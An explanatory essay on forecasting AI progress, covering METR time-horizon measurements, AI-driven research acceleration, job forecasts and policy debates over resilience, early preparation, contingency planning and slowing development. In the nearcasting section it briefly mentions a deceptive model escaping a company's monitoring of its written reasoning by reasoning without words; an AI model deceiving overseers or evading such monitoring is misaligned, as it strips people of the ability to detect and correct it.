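Many recent forecasts extend a measurement by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks and checks how often a model completes the same tasks. It then fits a curve to find the model's task time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

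Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will manage a month of work, or 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours,

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(167 ÷ 12) = doubling time × 3.8

Trends fitted to METR's results suggest that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every three to seven months, depending on the years included. If the doubling time is 89 days, AI would take 11 months to reach tasks that take a person a month. It would take 16 months if the doubling time is 131 days, and 26 months if it is 207 days. These estimates range from early 2027 to spring 2028, and the data aren't sufficient to choose between them.

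The starting point is just as uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving few that could show where it would fail. The table gives the wait in months.

| Doubling time | From 5 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| 131 days | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| 207 days | 34 | 26 | 9 |

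David Rein of METR said that he and his colleagues "really mean it" when they call the measurement "extremely noisy". Even this table assumes that the doubling time stays constant. AI 2027 forecasts that it will shorten, but the forecasters disagree about how much, and they doubt that any particular time horizon marks the point at which AI could replace programmers. They now give more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds programmers up.

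One wrong growth rate can spoil an otherwise good forecast. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used trends in spending, computing costs and the efficiency of training methods to forecast when advanced AI would arrive. A retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that her estimates of spending and computing costs were close, but that she had assumed efficiency would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% growth multiplies it by 243. The formula for errors in cost trends accounts for this kind of mistake.

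### What the time horizon leaves out

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. The first figure is nearly 11 times the second, a difference of 3.4 doublings. If both measures double every 131 days, models reach any given task length about 15 months later at 80% success than at 50%.

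A curve fitted through those two points would reach 95% success only for tasks of about two minutes. The curve is probably a poor guide that far from its middle, but it supports Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the headline figure doesn't measure reliability. He adds that the figure covers only software.

METR lists ways in which its tasks are easier than real ones, and Witkin quotes several in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task, so few call for judgement about what a good answer is. Models don't have to work with or against anyone else, they rarely have to ration a scarce resource, and a mistake rarely does lasting damage. Witkin concludes that people can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, since a model that can't do METR's tasks certainly can't do harder real ones, but progress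 on METR's tasks may be well ahead of progress on real work.

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures on how their own staff use AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from these figures that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from METR's data are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

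Part of the gap is a difference in measurement, because an expert in a field may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR uses. A fixed gap also matters less than its size suggests, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take less than two years at 131 days each. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which is more worrying for forecasters. Task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. But a few months at one company is weak evidence, and staff may give harder work to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

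The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person starts to give better value than an AI. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1.5%.

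### A surprise in November 2026

Forecasters had another surprise when METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. If so, AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

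Few forecasters had expected such a large speed-up. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more. They also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in August they had judged this one of the areas where reality lagged the scenario most.

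As a result, Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates much earlier. In August, Kokotajlo had thought there was an even chance that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, he and his colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They had moved their dates later during 2025, so a government relying on their forecasts would have had to change its plans twice in two years.

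METR's estimate may not deserve so much weight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own caveats that the index favours tasks that are easy to verify and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up, and a speed-up near 1.3 would have surprised hardly anyone.

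Researchers also disagree about what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. Both could be right, because companies spend money on staff and experiments as well as on training compute.

### Forecasts about jobs

Forecasts about employment have a weaker record, though only a few have reached their deadlines. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they do, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Early in 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that AI agents might join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90%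 of code within months. AI Forecast Ledger counts all three forecasts as misses.

AI 2027 made the more modest forecast that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find many users in 2025, while specialised agents would begin to change programming and research. The AI Futures Project grades this as broadly correct. By September 2025, Anthropic's programming agent was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year.

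Predicting what AI will do to a job takes at least two estimates. Suppose demand for software grows by a factor d while AI lets each programmer produce p times as much. The number of programmers then changes by a factor of

d ÷ p

If programmers become twice as productive and demand grows by half, a quarter of the jobs disappear. If demand triples, there are 50% more jobs. Someone who predicts the productivity gain perfectly can still be wrong about whether employment will rise or fall.

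Researchers don't yet agree on how much AI speeds up work. In METR's randomised trial of AI tools from early 2025, programmers took longer when they could use the tools. A later METR study found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks this estimate was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4 times in April 2026, and users of its most capable internal model put theirs at about 12 times in October. Infobae reports that METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

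On this record, people have forecast AI's capabilities better than its consequences, at least over one year, but that comparison is based on very few questions. Over three years, even good forecasters badly underestimated capabilities. The tournament's question about how many people in wealthy countries will be working or looking for work can't be scored until 2030, and even that is an eight-year forecast, two years short of long-range.

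## The dispute over how far ahead to think about AI

Researchers, officials and AI companies have drawn very different conclusions from this short record. Some want governments to stop relying on long-range forecasts about AI, while others want governments to prepare now for changes whose timing nobody can yet predict.

### Build resilience instead of relying on forecasts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only three ways:

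- Past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before.
- Theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.
- Judgement, backed by a good track record. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI, and ordinary scores barely register mistakes about rare events.

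They support the last point with a thought experiment. Two forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know every probability exactly, but one of them never gives an answer below 1%. On average, this makes that forecaster's Brier score worse by only

0.01³ ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0000003

Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if two forecasters answer different questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of telling which one is better.

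The number is so large mainly because of how they set up the comparison. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them in much the same way, and about 80,000 forecasts would be enough. A test of only very unlikely events would need far fewer. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, the chance that none happened would be only 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so 300 such questions could identify a forecaster who gives 1% to events that almost never happen. But nobody has 300 questions that resemble human extinction by AI, so the objection holds for the case they care about.

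The estimates also vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that when a democratic government stops companies from releasing AI models openly, it owes a justification to the people who would have benefited, and that an estimate based on an expert's hunch doesn't count as one. They don't object to academics or companies using such estimates for their own purposes.

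*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) proposes that governments try to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, meaning better able to limit damage and recover from it. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from a cyberattack whether a person or an AI carried it out. In slides with the same title, Narayanan adds that governments should help AI spread through the economy. He expects its transformative effects to take decades.

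That expectation is itself a long-range forecast, and so is their claim that drastic measures to control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would make things much worse. Forecasts that are too weak to justify restrictions are also too weak to show that restrictions would do harm. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the website LessWrong, adds that AI's effects may be gradual at first and still not follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Its writer thinks their policy advice may still be right, but for the opposite reason.

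Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they describe only what they consider the median outcome, and that they make predictions that would show whether they are wrong. They can also say that offline hospital records are useful however fast AI develops. The second point is a good defence of resilience, but it doesn't show that resilience will be enough.

### Some preparation can't wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the useful work that AI systems can do grows more than twenty-fold a year. If AI now did 1% as much research as people do, it would catch up in about a year and a half at twenty-fold annual growth, or in about three years if each twenty-fold increase took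 two years.

Economists have found reasons for doubt. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite evidence that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. Twenty-fold growth would easily overcome that, but only if AI can supply what research lacks. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, adding a million AI researchers won't shorten it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would speed up more in mathematics and computing than in drug development.

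"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" raises the worry that if AI sped up technological progress, people and institutions would not speed up to match. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been different and much riskier.

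An obvious reply is that people can leave these problems to superintelligence once it exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in many cases. There is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better. They would act early if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The problem will arrive before AI can help to solve it. For example, a small group might use AI to seize control of a country, and then control any superintelligence that came later.
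- An opportunity to solve the problem will close before then. Treaties set precedents, and new institutions take years to build.
- Early work would make good AI advice available sooner or to more people. Governments could, for instance, change the rules that stop civil servants from using the best models.

Some opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and one has a 20% chance of getting all the resources that superintelligence makes available. If that country values resources at the square root of its share, a guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45 to it, while the gamble is worth 0.20. It should gladly agree to share before the race ends, but once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

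MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of space shows how the conditions work. Nobody is about to settle other solar systems, and AI could probably help write the rules before anyone does, so the problem itself can wait. But they expect countries to make major new agreements about space by around 2027, and the last significant one stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A clause requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System might be easy to add now, while hardly anyone cares about it, and much harder once companies have ships ready. The case for acting early therefore depends on the second condition, and is only as strong as the evidence that a treaty is coming. Their evidence is mostly correspondence with senior international officials.

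An early rule that lasts 60 years can also preserve an early mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that leaders in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main challenges, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. They suggest temporary rules, or rules that take effect only when a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's. They also favour general measures, such as training officials to use AI. These approaches reduce the danger of guessing wrong, although a rule meant to be temporary may be hard to repeal if powerful companies come to benefit from it.

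### Start from systems like today's

A planner can avoid much of the guesswork by supposing that very powerful AI arrives while companies, governments and AI systems still look much as they do now. Holden Karnofsky called this "nearcasting" in 2022. The planner asks how a company would check that its next model was safe if that model could do its researchers' jobs, instead of asking what AI will be like in 2050.

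*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) gives a reason to focus on the near term. Shiller thinks people can probably extend current trends to 2030 without too much doubt, but that 2035 will depend heavily on what happens in 2030, and 2040 on what happens in 2035. He still tries to estimate how many AI systems will have traits such as stable goals and a personality, which might lead people to give them moral consideration. He expects there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but his 95% range covers several orders of magnitude. A company can decide how to treat the systems it will release next year without knowing the 2050 figure.

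Detailed scenarios such as AI 2027 apply similar reasoning month by month. A scenario writer has to decide which official learns about a dangerous model, how long after the company does, and what the law allows that official to do, rather than just say that governments will adapt to advanced AI. A reader who thinks the official would never find out may have found a weakness in real oversight, even if nothing else in the scenario happens.

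Powerful AI may not resemble today's systems, so plans based on those systems could fail. For example, a company might plan to catch a deceptive model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but this wouldn't work if the next kind of model reasoned without words. Fisher and Severini point out that people can't determine what a more general system would be like from a detailed knowledge of current AI.

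A defender of nearcasting can reply that plans based on today's AI will fit if advanced AI arrives soon, and that planners will have time to revise them if it arrives later. This is convincing for safety tests, which a company can rewrite every few months, but less so for treaties or power stations, which will still be in place when AI is no longer like today's.

### Treat forecasts as contingencies

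In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI) the way defence planners prepare for war. They define AGI as AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Military staff prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, because it is plausible and would be very serious.

They match each kind of policy to a different kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests, even before its release, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are. Help for workers can respond to changes in jobs and wages, but governments have to build the delivery systems in advance, because new benefits and training programmes take years to set up.

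They also suggest that planners who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider their plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest that people agree in advance to treat the automation of half of machine learning researchers' work as the start of an intelligence explosion. The share of work automated is hard to measure, however. If AI writes nearly all of a company's code while people choose every experiment, one observer might put the share at 90% and another at 30%.

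Sarma and colleagues don't want these triggers to set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, and policy hardly changed. They conclude that thresholds are hard to choose in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. But the same history supports making the responses automatic, because governments that did little when AI passed earlier milestones may also do little when a trigger only requires them to reconsider.

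Time is a more basic problem. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. If those leaders are right, it could arrive before much of the preparation the report proposes is finished. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting at once with the quickest measures. That is sensible, but it means an agency has to drop some of the others. It could probably give its staff access to new models for testing within months, but a new unemployment system would take years.

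The report also discusses how much to spend on an unlikely future. A simple rule is to prepare when

chance of the harm > cost of preparing ÷ loss that preparing would prevent

If preparing costs $1 and would prevent a $50 loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 2%. If the loss is $50,000, a chance above 0.002% is enough. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of argument can justify almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is bad enough. Precautions also have drawbacks, some of which are hard to see. For example, a strict rule might suit large companies that can afford lawyers but prevent a small one from starting.

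The researchers disclose that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the report's first drafts, while they directed, checked and revised the work. The models sometimes invented papers or gave the wrong year, so the researchers checked every citation against its source. They found no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but they acknowledge that different models may share blind spots. Readers can judge the arguments in the report more easily than they can notice one that all of the models left out.

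### Slow down to gain time

If AI is moving too fast for institutions to keep up, another response is to slow it down. Dario Amodei made this case in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Companies would need evaluators, or something like them, to check that others were keeping to an agreed pace, though evaluators alone don't slow development.

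Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to hold back a model. This shows that a company will sometimes wait without an agreement, but not that every company would. The earlier example of two firms racing to release a product explains why a company willing to wait may still want a promise from the others.

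President Trump objected more broadly, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowing never to "stifle" AI, as CBS News and the Associated Press reported. Those who want a slowdown have to explain what would happen if other countries did not slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that rules on AI would probably need international agreement, since rules without it could help the countries that ignored them.

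Later that month, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a wider dialogue about advanced AI, according to Axios. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditing, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". These steps could make a later agreement easier to reach, but neither commits anyone to a slower pace.

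MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leading country could also gain time by building a large lead and then using some of it to proceed more cautiously. It could promise to share the benefits so that its rivals have less reason to race. The promise would have to be believable, which they admit is very hard to achieve. Trying to build the lead may also prompt a rival to go faster.

They also suggest that speeding up some research now could slow the most dangerous period later. Suppose AI methods can become 1,000 times more efficient before they reach a limit. If human researchers achieve a 100-fold improvement before AI takes over the research, only a ten-fold improvement remains for the period of rapid change. If they achieve just a ten-fold improvement, a 100-fold improvement remains. The argument works only if such a limit exists and the faster research doesn't lead AI to take over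 the research too much earlier. Slowing the dangerous period also helps only if people use the extra time.

### How a prediction can become a plan

All these positions start from some picture of the future, and Fisher and Severini study how one picture can come to seem settled. They distinguish "transformationalists", who think AI will soon change society profoundly, from sceptics, who doubt it. They argue that the two camps disagree less about technology than about three broader questions: whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress will speed up, stay steady or stall.

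The belief that progress keeps accelerating is older than computers. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have also made wrong predictions. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who expected growth to level off in an S-curve, calculated that the share of people using the internet would settle at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%.

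Fisher and Severini think such beliefs can later be mistaken for evidence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used surveys of experts to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who carried out the surveys, and those who replied may already have been more interested in the idea than those who didn't. Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys partly measured a belief already popular in that community. Their suspicion is plausible, but they don't show how much this affected the answers.

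A prediction can also help bring about what it describes. If enough companies and governments believe AGI is certain to arrive, each will try to build it before the others, and their efforts will make its arrival more likely. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law as an earlier example. The chip industry used it as a planning target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

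An official who thinks the arrival of AGI is settled will ask how to adapt to it and may never ask whether to slow it down. Likewise, an official who is sure that change will take decades may see no need to prepare for anything faster. Even Sarma and colleagues, who recommend planning for a range of futures, mostly assume that current investment and progress will continue, and they don't develop the case in which AI stagnates.

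Fisher and Severini go too far when they suggest that the dispute comes down to questions that may never have full answers. Researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up research this year, even though nobody can prove what technology will be like in 2100. Fisher and Severini also accuse the transformationalists of relying on a kind of faith. That is a fair criticism of people who call the outcome inevitable, but a planner who gives rapid change a 10% chance doesn't need faith to prepare for it.

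### Disagreements about facts and about values

Much of the dispute is about facts that people could learn more about:

| Question | What people expect | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI change society? | Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress could take less than ten years | Whether research and the economy speed up, as well as benchmark scores |
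| How easily can people reverse early choices? | MacAskill and Moorhouse think some will last for a very long time | How often governments amend or repeal rules on AI once companies have adapted to them |
| How much warning will there be? | Sarma and colleagues fear that it could be too little for institutions to act | The time between the first signs of earlier harms and the harms themselves |

The speed of AI development matters mostly because faster development shortens the warning before a harm, so defences may be finished too late, as a sea wall can be. People who expect clear evidence of a harm to appear years before it becomes severe can reasonably favour resilience and patience. Those who expect only a few months' warning will want to start preparing early or slow AI down.

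People who agree on all of this may still want different policies. Suppose everyone accepts that delaying advanced AI by a year would lower the chance of a disaster from 5% to 4%, but that society would certainly lose 10 units of benefit, such as earlier medical treatments. The delay is worthwhile if the disaster would be more than 1,000 times as bad as losing one unit (10 ÷ 0.01). Forecasts can't settle whether it would be that bad, because the answer depends partly on how much weight people give to future generations who would never be born and to patients who would die during the delay.

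The two sides may also disagree about who should have to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor want a government to justify a restriction to the people it will burden. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which people have to buy before there is any sign of fire. A government can follow both principles when it trains its own staff to test AI models, because this costs little and restricts nobody. If it wants to stop a company from training a model, it has to choose between the two principles.
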